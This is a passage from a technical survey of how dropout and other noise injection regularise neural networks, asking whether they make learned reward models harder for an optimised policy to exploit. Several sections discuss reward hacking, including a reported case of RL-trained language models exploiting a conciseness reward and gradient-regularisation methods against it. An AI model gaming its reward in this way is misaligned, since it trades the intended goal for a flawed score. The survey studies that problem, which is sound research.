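averaged over the data. Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output as input i changes. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, and the formula reduces to s² Σ wᵢ². Tikhonov regularisation is the general name for penalties of this kind, which favour smooth functions.

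The result depends on the noise being small, because Bishop dropped all the higher-order terms. A penalty on slopes at the training points gives no guarantee about slopes further away, and an optimiser can exploit those. For example, suppose a network with one input has the term 100·max(0, x − 1.5) in its output and is trained only on examples with x = 1. The term is zero and flat at x = 1, so its slope penalty is zero, and noise of size 0.01 almost never reaches the steep part. An optimiser that can move x to 1.6 gains 10 from this term.

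Dropout noise is not small in this sense, since at p = 0.5 it either doubles an input or sets it to zero. In the same example, it would often set x to 2, where the term equals 50, so training would strongly favour removing the term. For the linear model, the penalty formulas are exact at any noise level because there is no curvature to ignore. For other models, Bishop's formula is a poor guide to dropout at the usual rates.

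### Rescaling an input

Changing an input's units changes the weight decay penalty but not the dropout penalty. Suppose a model uses a length in metres with a weight of 2. In millimetres the input is 1,000 times larger, and a weight of 0.002 gives the same predictions. Weight decay penalises the new weight a million times less. The dropout penalty stays the same, because it depends only on the contribution wᵢxᵢ, which has not changed.

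The same difference applies to cancelling weights. If both inputs in the earlier example are multiplied by 10, the weights (1, −0.9) give the same output as (10, −9) did before. The dropout penalty is still 181, but the penalty from weight decay or additive noise with λ = s² = 1 falls to 1.81. In a network with more layers, training can do this rescaling itself.

Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, measured the dropout penalty by how much worse a network fits the data when training minimises the dropout loss instead of the ordinary loss. They proved that rescaling the inputs does not change this penalty in networks of any depth. They also showed that the equivalent penalty for weight decay depends on the scale of the inputs.

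Shifting an input is different, because dropout sets dropped inputs to zero, and a shift changes which original value zero represents. If an input is equally often 99 and 101, its mean square is 10,001, and dropout penalises its weight very heavily. Subtracting 100 from the input reduces the mean square to 1. Srivastava and colleagues describe the penalty as scaling with the standard deviation of each input, which is true only if the inputs are first centred on zero.

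The factor xᵢ² also keeps the penalty small for weights on rare features. Suppose a feature equals 1 in 1 per cent of the training examples and 0 in the rest. A weight of 10 on it adds 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the average of Σ wᵢ²xᵢ², as much as a weight of 1 on a feature that is always present. If the learned objective has such a weight, a policy optimised against it may produce the feature far more often than it occurs in the training data, gaining 10 each time.

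### The adaptive penalty in logistic regression

Many learned objectives predict a choice rather than a number. Reward models, for instance, are usually trained with a logistic loss on the difference between two answers' scores. Logistic regression, the one-layer version, converts its output f into a probability ŷ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) that the label is 1. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label.

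Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the penalty for this case. The loss is log(1 + eᶠ) − yf, where y is 0 or 1. Masking leaves the average of f unchanged, so the part containing the label adds nothing to the penalty. But log(1 + eᶠ) curves upwards, so random disturbances to f raise its average. The increase is roughly half the curvature times the variance of the disturbance. The curvature is ŷ(1 − ŷ) and the variance is the one derived for the linear model, so the penalty on an example is approximately

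½ (q/p) ŷ(1 − ŷ) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

Wager and colleagues call the penalty adaptive because its strength depends on the prediction. The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) is 0.25 when ŷ = 0.5 and about 0.01 when ŷ = 0.99, so the same contributions add about 25 times less to the penalty when the prediction is that confident. A large weight therefore adds little to the penalty if its feature is usually absent and leads to confident predictions when present.

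They tested this in a simulation with 50 informative features, each active in only 4 per cent of examples, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. Each training set had 75 examples. On test examples where an informative feature was active, dropout reached 73 per cent accuracy and weight decay reached 66 per cent. Over all test examples, most of which contained no usable information, dropout reached 55 per cent and weight decay 53 per cent. Dropout suits text classification because many informative words are rare, and it did better than weight decay on all six text-classification tasks they tried, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

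According to one of their footnotes, dropout favours features that are rare and "positively co-adapted with other features", meaning that the features together produce a confident prediction. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of co-adaptation, in which dropout discourages dependence between features in general. In logistic regression, the penalty depends strongly on whether the features' contributions reinforce or cancel each other.

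In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2014) made this precise by analysing the exact penalty instead of the approximation. If any training example has two contributions of opposite sign, scaling up the weights makes the penalty grow without limit. If no example does, the penalty stays below q log 2, or about 0.35 at q = 0.5, however large the weights become.

The following values are for two inputs equal to 1 and p = 0.5, calculated from the two formulas.

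| Weights | Approximate penalty | Exact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| (1, 0) | 0.098 | 0.097 |
| (10, −9) | 17.8 | 4.4 |
| (10, 0) | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| (10, 10) | below 0.000001 | 0.17 |

The approximation is good for small weights, but it overstates the penalty on the cancelling pair about fourfold and misses nearly all of the penalty on large weights that agree. The exact penalty on the cancelling pair is still 4.4 if the conflict occurs in every example. A model with all its weights at zero has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, so ignoring both inputs would give a lower loss than keeping the pair. If the conflict occurs in 1 per cent of examples, the average penalty is only 0.044, and a modest gain in accuracy would be enough to offset it.

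In the last two rows of the table, raising the second weight from 0 to 10 halves the penalty, because the model then has a second source for the same prediction. But moving each input by 0.1 now raises the score by 2.0, slightly more than with the cancelling pair. Dropout under a logistic loss can thus leave a model with very steep responses, provided they all point the same way. If the gold score is again the average of the inputs, the policy has to raise it to raise the proxy, but the proxy exaggerates the improvement twentyfold.

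Penalising conflicting contributions can also make a model worse. Helmbold and Long constructed data in which one input matches the label in 90 per cent of examples and each of the others matches it in only slightly more than half, but a majority vote of the others is always right. Training with weak weight decay produces a perfect classifier. With more than 125 inputs and a drop rate of 0.5, dropout puts too much weight on the one good input and gets at least 10 per cent of examples wrong, because the majority vote requires many contributions that conflict in every example, and dropout penalises such conflict. The dropout-trained model would also be easier for an optimiser to exploit, since one input has so much influence. On other data in the same paper, dropout produces a perfect classifier, while weight decay of ordinary strength gets at least one example in seven wrong.

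### Masks that drop both partners together

Every penalty on cancelling weights derived so far requires the noise to separate the partners. Suppose one mask covers both inputs in the linear example, so that they are always kept or dropped together. The terms for different inputs in step 4 no longer average zero, and the penalty becomes

(q/p)(Σ wᵢxᵢ)².

At p = 0.5, this penalty is 1 for all three pairs of weights, so it does not steer training towards the harmless pairs over the cancelling one. Partly correlated masks also weaken the penalty on cancelling weights. If the masks have a correlation of ρ, the penalty on (10, −9) is 181 − 180ρ, which falls to 19 when ρ = 0.9. Additive noise has the same weakness when both inputs receive the same random number, which is why Bishop had to assume that the noise on different inputs is uncorrelated.

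Two units share noise when they depend on the same earlier unit. For example, a unit with activation 1 might feed two others, which copy it and pass it on with weights of 10 and −9. Masking the two copies separately gives a penalty of 181 at p = 0.5. Masking only the earlier unit gives a penalty of 1, because both copies either double or become zero together.

In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) found a related effect for additive noise. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs of a network whose first layer is random and fixed, and train only the weights after that layer. With many noisy copies of each example, the noise acts as a weighted ridge penalty with two parts. One part applies to each weight separately. The other depends on how the units combine their inputs, and is small when two units with similar incoming weights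 have outgoing weights that cancel. Part of the derivation rests on a conjecture that they checked in simulations but did not prove.

Copying can also protect a cancellation from independent masks. If the contribution of 10 is divided equally among 100 units and the contribution of −9 among another 100, the output is still 1, but the penalty at p = 0.5 falls from 181 to 100 × 0.1² + 100 × 0.09² = 1.81. A unit-by-unit mask hardly disturbs either group, because about half of its units are nearly always present. The groups still oppose each other as strongly as the two original units did, and an optimiser that can move each group as a whole has as much to gain.

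## How the effect changes in deep networks

In a linear model, masking leaves the average output unchanged, and the dropout penalties derived so far all depend on that. Most networks place nonlinear units between a mask and the output, usually rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU whose inputs are 1 and −1 outputs zero. If a mask removes only the second input, the unit outputs a positive number, so dropout raises its average output above zero.

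With f again the full network's output, y the target and D the disturbance from the mask, the dropout penalty for squared loss is

(mean of D²) + 2(f − y) × (mean of D).

In a linear model, only the first term remains, so the penalty cannot be negative. With ReLUs, the second term depends on the target and can have either sign.

### A penalty below zero

Helmbold and Long analysed ReLU networks with squared loss and masks on both the inputs and the hidden units, mostly at p = 0.5. One of their examples has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with every weight equal to 1. The input is (1, −1) and the target is 8. Both hidden units receive 1 − 1 = 0, so without dropout, the network outputs 0 and has a loss of 64.

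Under dropout, the two inputs and two hidden units have 16 equally likely masks. The output can be nonzero only if the mask keeps the first input and drops the second. The first input then becomes 2, both hidden units output 2, and each hidden unit that the mask keeps passes on 4.

- One mask keeps both hidden units, for an output of 8 and a loss of 0.
- Two masks keep one hidden unit, for an output of 4 and a loss of 16.
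- The other 13 masks give an output of 0 and a loss of 64.

The average is (0 + 32 + 832)/16 = 54, so the dropout penalty is −10. The formula gives the same result, 6 − 16 = −10, because D has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 6. With a target of 0 instead of 8, the same weights would have a penalty of +6. The penalty also doesn't always rise with the drop rate. For the target of 8, it is about −2.7 at a drop rate of 0.1, −10 at 0.5 and +169 at 0.9.

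The dropout loss therefore understates the error of these weights, because a few masks happen to bring the output closer to the target. This matters for a learned objective, since a policy usually trains against the full network, which has the larger error. Helmbold and Long proved that a negative penalty requires at least one negative weight, input or bias. Without one, no ReLU receives a negative input and the network behaves like a linear model. Almost every trained network meets this requirement, so it rarely rules out a negative penalty.

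### Negative weights that steady the output

Helmbold and Long also found data on which dropout itself creates cancelling weights. In half the examples, the inputs are all 0 and the target is 0. In the other half, the inputs are all 1 and the target is 1. A network with no negative weights can fit this data perfectly, because the target is the average of the inputs. But if the hidden layers are wide enough and there are either two inputs or more than 18, every network that minimises the dropout loss at p = 0.5 has at least one negative weight.

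This happens because masks change how many inputs remain, and negative weights can keep that change from reaching later layers. With two inputs, one hidden unit can compute max(0, x₁) and another max(0, x₂ − x₁). The table compares the sum of these two units with a plain average of the inputs when both inputs are 1.

| Mask on the inputs | Inputs after rescaling | Average of the inputs | Sum of the two hidden units |
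|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Only first kept | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Only second kept | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Neither kept | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| No dropout | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The average changes with the mask, but the sum of the two hidden units stays the same unless both inputs are missing. Using many copies of this pair of hidden units also makes the result robust to masks on the hidden units themselves. The same construction extends to any number of inputs if each hidden unit responds only when its own input is present and all earlier inputs are missing.

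A network without negative weights cannot level off like this. Each additional input that a mask keeps raises the network's average output by at least as much as the previous one, so an output that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the inputs must keep rising. With 20 inputs, such a network has a dropout loss of at least 0.0014, while the loss of the construction with negative weights approaches 0.0000005 as the hidden layers get wider.

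Helmbold and Long describe this use of negative weights as "arguably" co-adaptation, and the hedge is reasonable. The weights of −1 and +1 in the second unit cancel whenever both inputs are present, and fitting the data doesn't require them. But the unit also acts as a backup for the first input, the kind of redundancy dropout is supposed to encourage.

For a learned objective, the construction has two drawbacks. First, the full network outputs about 0.5 instead of the target of 1, because training halves a sum of 2 to reach the target, but the sum without masks is only 1. Second, an optimiser can exploit the network. For positive inputs, the two units together compute the larger of x₁ and x₂. If the gold score is the average of the inputs, an optimiser can raise one input and lower the other by the same amount, which raises the proxy score without changing the gold score. A network that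 averaged its inputs would not allow this. The damage is limited, however, because the sum of the two units never rises by more than an input does, whereas the weights (10, −9) in the earlier linear example amplified small changes 19-fold.

Helmbold and Long trained 1,000 pairs of networks on this data to find out whether ordinary training has the same tendency. Each network had five inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. The two networks in a pair had the same starting weights, but only one used dropout. The dropout network ended with more negative weights in 584 pairs, fewer in 338 and the same number in 78, so the tendency is real but modest. The count ignores the size of the weights and whether they cancel. Dropout can also lower the count by reviving hidden units that are stuck at zero and would otherwise keep their negative starting weights.

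### Scaling one layer against another

Multiplying a ReLU's total input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Training can therefore multiply all the weights in one layer by c, divide those in the next layer by c, and adjust the biases to match, without changing the network's output. Helmbold and Long showed that this holds under every dropout mask, so the dropout loss and the dropout penalty do not change either. So the dropout loss never has an isolated minimum, because any solution belongs to a continuous family of equally good rescaled solutions.

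Weight decay, however, penalizes members of this family differently. A hidden unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 10 has a sum of squared weights of 101. Changing both weights to about 3.2 preserves their product and lowers the sum to 20. Dropout doesn't favor either version, and both are equally exploitable because a policy responds only to the output.

The invariance also makes cancelling weights harder to find by inspection. Outgoing weights of 10 and −9 look suspicious, but weights of 0.1 and −0.09 have the same effect if the activations are 100 times larger. Researchers checking whether dropout has removed cancellation therefore need to compare the units' contributions (weight times activation) instead of their weights.

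### How the penalty grows with depth

Depth allows small weights to produce large outputs, and the dropout penalty responds to the outputs. Helmbold and Long considered a network with K inputs equal to 1, n units in each hidden layer and d layers of weights, all of them equal and positive. If the network outputs exactly its target y, its dropout penalty at p = 0.5 is

y² × [(1 + 1/K)(1 + 1/n)ᵈ⁻¹ − 1].

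When K = n = 10 and every weight is 1, a network with one hidden layer has an output of 100 and a penalty of 2,100. Adding a second hidden layer raises the output to 1,000 and the penalty to 331,000, while the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, rises only from 110 to 210.

This exponential growth comes mainly from the growing output. If the target stays at 1 and the weights shrink to fit it, adding a second hidden layer raises the penalty only from 0.21 to 0.33. In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units per hidden layer, 100 layers of weights would bring the penalty to only about 0.11, because wide layers average out most of the dropout noise. Noise on the weights can have the opposite effect. In *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023) found that perturbing every layer at once makes the variance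 of the output explode as a network gets wider.

A penalty on large outputs, like Bishop's penalty on slopes, applies only at the training examples, which may limit its usefulness against a policy optimized to produce large outputs.

### Results that support the usual account

Other analyses conclude that dropout does discourage co-adaptation. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer, masks on that layer only, and uncorrelated inputs with a mean square of 1. If aᵢ is the length of hidden unit i's incoming weight vector and bᵢ the length of its outgoing one, the dropout penalty is

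(q/p) Σ aᵢ²bᵢ².

The weights of a linear network can be redistributed among its hidden units without changing its output. The penalty is lowest when the product aᵢbᵢ is the same for every unit, and Mianjy and colleagues proved that every optimal solution has this property. They describe the result as "akin to preventing co-adaptation", because many units have a limited influence instead of a few having a large one. An optimal solution also has the smallest sum of products that can produce the same function, so its units don't needlessly cancel each other's contributions.

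The result held in simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units. The products became equal during training, and did so faster at higher drop rates. Dropout also favoured low-rank solutions, which respond to fewer independent combinations of the inputs. This could remove some weak directions that a policy might otherwise exploit, but it would also remove weak directions that carry real information.

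*Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) disputed Helmbold and Long's conclusion about co-adaptation. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and found that the penalty has the same form as in the linear model, with hidden activations in place of inputs. They used this penalty to bound the gap between a network's error on training data and its error on new data. The bound assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is no longer true once a policy starts to choose the inputs.

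The two sides disagree mainly because they put the dropout masks in different places. In Arora and colleagues' networks, the masks act on the last hidden layer, and the output only adds up what remains. Dropout therefore leaves the average output unchanged, its penalty cannot be negative, and contributions that cancel each other always raise that penalty. In Helmbold and Long's networks, masks also act on the inputs, before the ReLUs, so negative weights in the hidden layer can reduce the noise before it reaches the output.

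Helmbold and Long also used inputs that always agree, so any one of them could replace the rest, while Mianjy and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs. Arora and colleagues call the assumption of uncorrelated inputs strong and argue that without it, dropout in linear networks does not limit complexity in any meaningful way. Real data lie between these two cases, and large networks often have dropout masks before nonlinear units, so neither set of results transfers directly to a reward model.

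### Effects of the penalty and of the noise itself

Dropout also influences training by making each step random. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, call this influence the implicit effect and the change in the expected loss the explicit effect. To separate the two, they averaged the gradients over several dropout masks for each example, which makes each step less noisy without changing the expected loss. In recurrent language models trained on small text datasets, predictions on held-out text got worse as the number of masks increased. Adding suitable noise back to the gradients restored the original performance, so the noise itself was helping.

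Wei and colleagues then replaced dropout with formulas for each effect. For a network with a single output, their explicit penalty is proportional to

(q/p) × (curvature of the loss) × Σ hᵢ²(∂f/∂hᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is an activation and ∂f/∂hᵢ is the slope of the output as that activation changes. The table shows the best results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 890,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

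| Training method | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| Weight decay | 112.0 |
| Explicit penalty only | 84.5 |
| Explicit penalty and added gradient noise | 73.0 |
| Dropout | 73.8 |

Most of the gain came from the penalty, and the rest came from noise in the steps. Leaving the curvature of the loss out of the penalty gave a perplexity of 108.8, hardly better than weight decay. The curvature is high for words that are plausible but uncertain under the model. As in logistic regression, dropout does little to stabilise predictions that are already confident.

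The derivation omits a term that multiplies the slope of the loss by the curvature of the network. That term is the small-noise version of 2(f − y) × (mean of D), the part of the formula that made the penalty negative in Helmbold and Long's example. The close match in perplexity suggests that the omitted term mattered little in these language models. However, perplexity on ordinary text would not reveal a few cancelling pairs that rarely affect predictions.

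The implicit effect also depends on the amount of training data. Wei and colleagues trained a Transformer on 103 million tokens and reached a perplexity of 23.4 with one mask per example and 23.1 with four. On a fifth of the data, the perplexity was 46.1 with one mask and 47.4 with four.

When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, ordinary gradient descent stops at the first one it reaches. In *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) proved that dropout keeps moving the weights among perfect fits, towards a lower penalty. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × noise variance). Adding random errors to the labels has a similar effect but is slower by a further factor of 1/(learning rate), which is 100 at a learning rate of 0.01. The proof covers only very small steps and low drop rates,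 but it shows how dropout could gradually shrink a cancellation that the data leave undetermined.

### How a network escapes additive noise

The same scaling can also stop additive noise from discouraging cancelling weights. Suppose two hidden units each have an activation of 1 and outgoing weights of 10 and −9, and each activation receives independent noise with a variance of 1. As in the linear model, the noise adds 181 to the expected squared loss. If training makes the incoming weights 100 times larger and the outgoing weights 100 times smaller, the two units still cancel to give an output of 1, but the noise adds only 0.0181 to the expected loss.

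Multiplicative noise prevents this because it grows with the activations. After the same rescaling, each activation is 100, dropout noise at p = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 100, and the penalty is still 181. A developer who prefers additive noise can use weight decay to discourage large incoming weights, or normalise the activations before adding the noise. Noise on the network's inputs is harder to avoid because training cannot enlarge the inputs. But a deep network can still learn to filter it out, as the negative weights in the earlier example filtered out masks.

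Noise can even make weights larger. In *Semantic Hashing* (2009), Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a network to compress documents into short codes, and added Gaussian noise to the total input of each code unit. These units are logistic, with outputs between 0 and 1. If the total input is 1, noise of −2 changes the output from 0.73 to 0.27. If the total input is 10, the same noise changes the output only from 0.99995 to 0.9997. Training therefore favoured total inputs far from zero, which require larger weights or biases, and the codes became nearly binary. Salakhutdinov and Hinton wanted binary codes because they make it quick to look up similar documents.

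Saturating units also weaken the protection that multiplicative noise provides. Halving a sigmoid unit's total input from 10 to 5 leaves its output above 0.99, while halving it from 1 to 0.5 lowers the output from 0.73 to 0.62. Multiplicative noise prevents a network from reducing the noise's effect by enlarging its activations only if later layers have to scale them back down, as they do with ReLUs. A saturated unit is insensitive to noise at its usual inputs but very sensitive near its threshold, so an optimiser that can reach the threshold may gain a lot from a small change.

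### Dropout in current language models

Most of the classic evidence for dropout comes from networks trained on the same examples many times. Large language models are usually trained on so much text that each passage appears about once. Dropout then has little overfitting to prevent, but its masks still make learning harder. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) notes that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a drop rate of 0.1, but that the published descriptions of more recent open models such as LLaMA do not mention using dropout.

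Liu and colleagues tested whether language models should be trained without dropout. They trained BERT, which predicts missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next word, on a single pass through their data. Models trained without dropout predicted held-out text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. They were also marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training also gave worse results than not using it. In the larger Pythia model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, a drop rate of 0.3 did more harm than 0.15.

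Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method succeeded slightly more often in models trained without dropout, and another showed no significant difference. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would fit the evidence that dropout increases redundancy, but they did not look for the copies directly. If the explanation is right, dropout could also make a mistaken preference in a reward model harder to remove.

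These results cover pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. When Liu and colleagues later adapted the BERT models to specific tasks, they used drop rates of 0.1 and 0.15 for all of them, because this stage went through the data two or three times. Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a pretrained language model to human comparisons. The pretraining results therefore don't settle whether dropout makes a reward model more accurate, which may depend on how often training repeats those comparisons.

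The case for dropout is stronger when a model trains on the same data more than once. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed using no dropout during the first pass through the data and raising the drop rate with each later pass. *No Train No Gain* (2023) describes dropout as effective for pretraining on repeated data, but notes that even the largest models typically train for no more than one pass. If developers run short of new text and repeat more of their existing data, dropout could become useful in pretraining again.

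Developers also commonly switch dropout off in reinforcement learning, but for a different reason. In proximal policy optimisation, a standard method, the system records the probability of each token the policy generates. Training then compares these probabilities with the policy's current ones to judge how far the policy has moved. If every calculation uses a new dropout mask, the probabilities differ even when the weights have not changed. A token might have a probability of 0.5 under one mask and 0.4 under another, giving a ratio of 0.8, which is already at the limit beyond which common settings stop rewarding further change.

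Dropout masks can also distort the KL divergence, which training often penalises to keep the policy close to the original model. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens at each position, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 under one mask and 0.4 and 0.6 under another. The KL divergence is about 0.02 per token, or about 4 over an answer of 200 tokens, although the policy has learned nothing. This is a reason not to use dropout in the policy during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't apply to the earlier stage, when a reward model is trained on comparisons.

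## Noise on the weights, flat optima and reward accuracy

Adding noise to the weights doesn't change the solution of a one-layer linear model, but in deeper networks it steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Some researchers argue that a policy at a flat optimum is less likely to exploit errors in its reward.

### The curvature penalty

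Let L(w) be the training loss at weights w, and let each weight wᵢ receive independent noise εᵢ with mean zero and variance s². If the noise is small,

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss in weight i, and Hᵢⱼ is a second derivative, which measures how that slope changes as weight j moves. Now average over the noise. The slope terms vanish because each εᵢ averages zero, and the terms with i ≠ j vanish because the noise on different weights is independent. Each term with i = j leaves ½s²Hᵢᵢ, so the average loss is approximately

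L(w) + (s²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ.

The sum of the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ, called the trace of the matrix, measures the total curvature of the loss. Suppose two solutions each have one weight and a loss of zero, with curvatures of 1 and 100. Noise with s = 0.1 adds 0.005 to the first loss and 0.5 to the second. Training minimizes the loss with noise, so it would favor the flatter solution even if that solution's loss without noise were 0.49 higher.

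This penalty does discourage cancelling weights. Suppose a network has an input of 1, and each hidden unit i multiplies it by an incoming weight aᵢ and an outgoing weight bᵢ, contributing aᵢbᵢ to the output. If the network fits its target perfectly, small noise on all the weights adds s² Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) to the squared loss. For a unit that contributes c, a² + b² is at least 2|c|, so contributions of 10 and −9 add at least 38s², compared with 2s² for two contributions of 0.5. Dividing each large contribution among 100 units, which cut the dropout penalty from 181 to 1.81, leaves the minimum penalty under weight noise at 38s².

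Orvieto and colleagues derived penalties of this kind, based on absolute values instead of squares, for several simple models. The exact penalty in the example also includes an s⁴ term for every hidden unit, and in very wide networks these extra terms produce the exploding variance that Orvieto and colleagues warned about. Adding noise to only one randomly chosen layer at each step removes the extra terms. In their test on an image classifier with about 94.4 per cent accuracy, this version increased accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

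Flatness depends partly on how a network's weights represent its function. Rescaling one ReLU layer and compensating in the next leaves the output unchanged but can change the curvature, by a factor of five in the earlier example with weights of 1 and 10. For this reason, Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, caution that the observed link between flatness and accuracy on new data need not be causal.

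### Noise that the next step takes back

The curvature formula assumes that the noise is temporary. Training measures the slope at the displaced weights, then applies the update to the original ones. If a developer instead adds noise after each update and leaves it there, the displacements accumulate. The 2022 paper compares the two procedures, where η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient and ξ is the random noise:

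- uncorrelated noise: w ← w − η∇L(w) + ξ(new)
- anticorrelated noise: w ← w − η∇L(w) + ξ(new) − ξ(old)

The second rule subtracts the previous step's noise as it adds the next, so successive disturbances tend to point in opposite directions. Let z be the weights minus their latest noise. The rule becomes z ← z − η∇L(z + ξ), which is the same as the temporary procedure, so on average z descends the loss plus the curvature penalty.

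Orvieto and colleagues analysed the loss ½v²‖u‖², where v is one weight and u is a list of d others. Every point with v = 0 has zero loss, but the loss is flatter around points where u is smaller. Plain gradient descent stops at the first point it reaches with v = 0. Uncorrelated noise with standard deviation s on each weight adds ds² to ‖u‖² per step on average, and if d is large, this growth outweighs the pull towards smaller u. In a simulation with d = 100, uncorrelated noise raised ‖u‖² to more than four times its starting value, while anticorrelated noise reduced it to less than a quarter.

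They found the same ordering in an image classifier, where anticorrelated noise led to flatter and more accurate solutions than any amount of uncorrelated noise. Dropout resembles anticorrelated noise in that training discards each mask after one step.

Temporary noise also favours flat solutions in a second way. Gradient descent tends to settle where the largest curvature is about 2 divided by the learning rate, or 40 at a learning rate of 0.05, because its steps overshoot in sharper places. In *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) found that Gaussian noise on the weights lowers this level. More noise lowered it further, and so did averaging each step over fewer noise samples. The number of samples does not affect the expected loss, so the effect of using fewer must come from the randomness of the steps, as did part of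 dropout's benefit in the language models of Wei and colleagues. In three types of image classifier, lower curvature was associated with higher accuracy on new images.

These experiments, like the original dropout benchmarks, measured accuracy on images similar to the training images, not on the unusual inputs that a policy might find.

### Narrow and broad errors

Noise can also be added to the weights while the policy trains against a finished reward model. Training then maximizes a score instead of minimizing a loss. At a peak, the second derivatives are negative or zero, so the curvature term lowers the average score, with the largest drop at sharp peaks.

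This protects against exploitation when the errors in the proxy score are narrow compared with the noise, but not when they are wide. For example, suppose that answers lie along a line and that the proxy score has a false peak of height 10 and width 0.1, and a false hill of height 3 and width 5. If noise moves each answer to a random point within an interval of width 1 around it, an answer aimed at the peak hits it a tenth of the time, so the peak adds only 1 to its average score. An answer aimed at the centre of the hill always stays on the hill and still scores 3.

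Suppose good answers score 2 over another wide region. Without noise, the policy chooses the false peak. With noise, the narrow false peak scores less than the good answers, but the policy chooses the broad false hill instead. Noise of width 10 would cut the false hill to 1.5, but it would also cut the score of an equally wide region of good answers by the same proportion.

A preference for long answers could be even broader. If the proxy score rises by the same amount with each extra word, it has no curvature for noise to penalise, so noise that leaves the average answer length unchanged also leaves the average score unchanged.

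The closest match to this kind of noise in large language models is the method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025). At each step, it makes about 30 copies of a model, adds different Gaussian noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the original weights in the direction of the noise that produced above-average scores, which raises the average reward of nearby models. Qiu and colleagues report that when they trained models to answer concisely, the models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless a penalty was added, while those trained with evolution strategies behaved reasonably without one. They attribute this to optimising a whole distribution of models. But the two methods also differ in how they explore and how they compute updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

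### From flat weights to an accurate reward

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give the most developed argument that flatness limits exploitation. They want the policy to stay where the proxy still ranks its answers correctly. Measuring that directly would require new human comparisons throughout training, so they instead penalise the squared length of the gradient of the average proxy score with respect to the policy's weights, which is easier to compute.

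1. **Flat in the weights.** The penalty steers the policy towards flat peaks. At the exact top of any peak the gradient is zero, but training usually hovers nearby. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the gradient is 0.1 if the curvature is 1 and 10 if it is 100, so the sharper peak has a penalty 10,000 times larger.
2. **Stable in the actions.** An action here is a whole answer. Assume that the policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, and that small changes to the weights can shift the mean action in any direction. Assume also that the proxy is smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β per unit of distance. A policy at a flat peak then rarely produces a "sharp pair", meaning two actions within a distance δ whose proxy scores differ by more than K.
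3. **An accurate proxy.** Assume that the true reward changes slowly, by at most L per unit of distance. Two actions within δ then differ by at most Lδ in true reward. If K is larger than Lδ, the proxy exaggerates the difference in every sharp pair.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that these exaggerations raise the proxy's logistic loss above that of the true reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × (probability of a sharp pair),

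where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a difference in scores into the probability that people prefer one answer. If K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the proxy predicts a preference of at least 95 per cent where the true figure is at most 62. With a tenth of all pairs sharp, the extra loss is at least 0.022.

This inequality implies that a proxy with many sharp pairs is inaccurate, but a proxy with none can also be inaccurate. For example, the false hill of height 3 could slope gently enough to contain no sharp pairs. A flat optimum therefore rules out one source of error, and the proxy is accurate only if it also has few errors of other kinds.

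The smoothness assumption also makes the guarantee weakest for very narrow peaks. Even the smoothest peak of height 10 and width 0.1 needs a β of about 16,000. If the policy's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound in step 2 covers only slopes above about 1,270, but this peak's slope never exceeds 400. The theorem can therefore fail to cover the kind of error that motivates the method.

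Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that language models fit their assumptions poorly, because the models choose from discrete tokens and there is no obvious distance between two answers. They suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps using the model's internal activations. Even then, the true reward in mathematics can jump when one digit of the answer changes. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

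### Tests against a KL penalty

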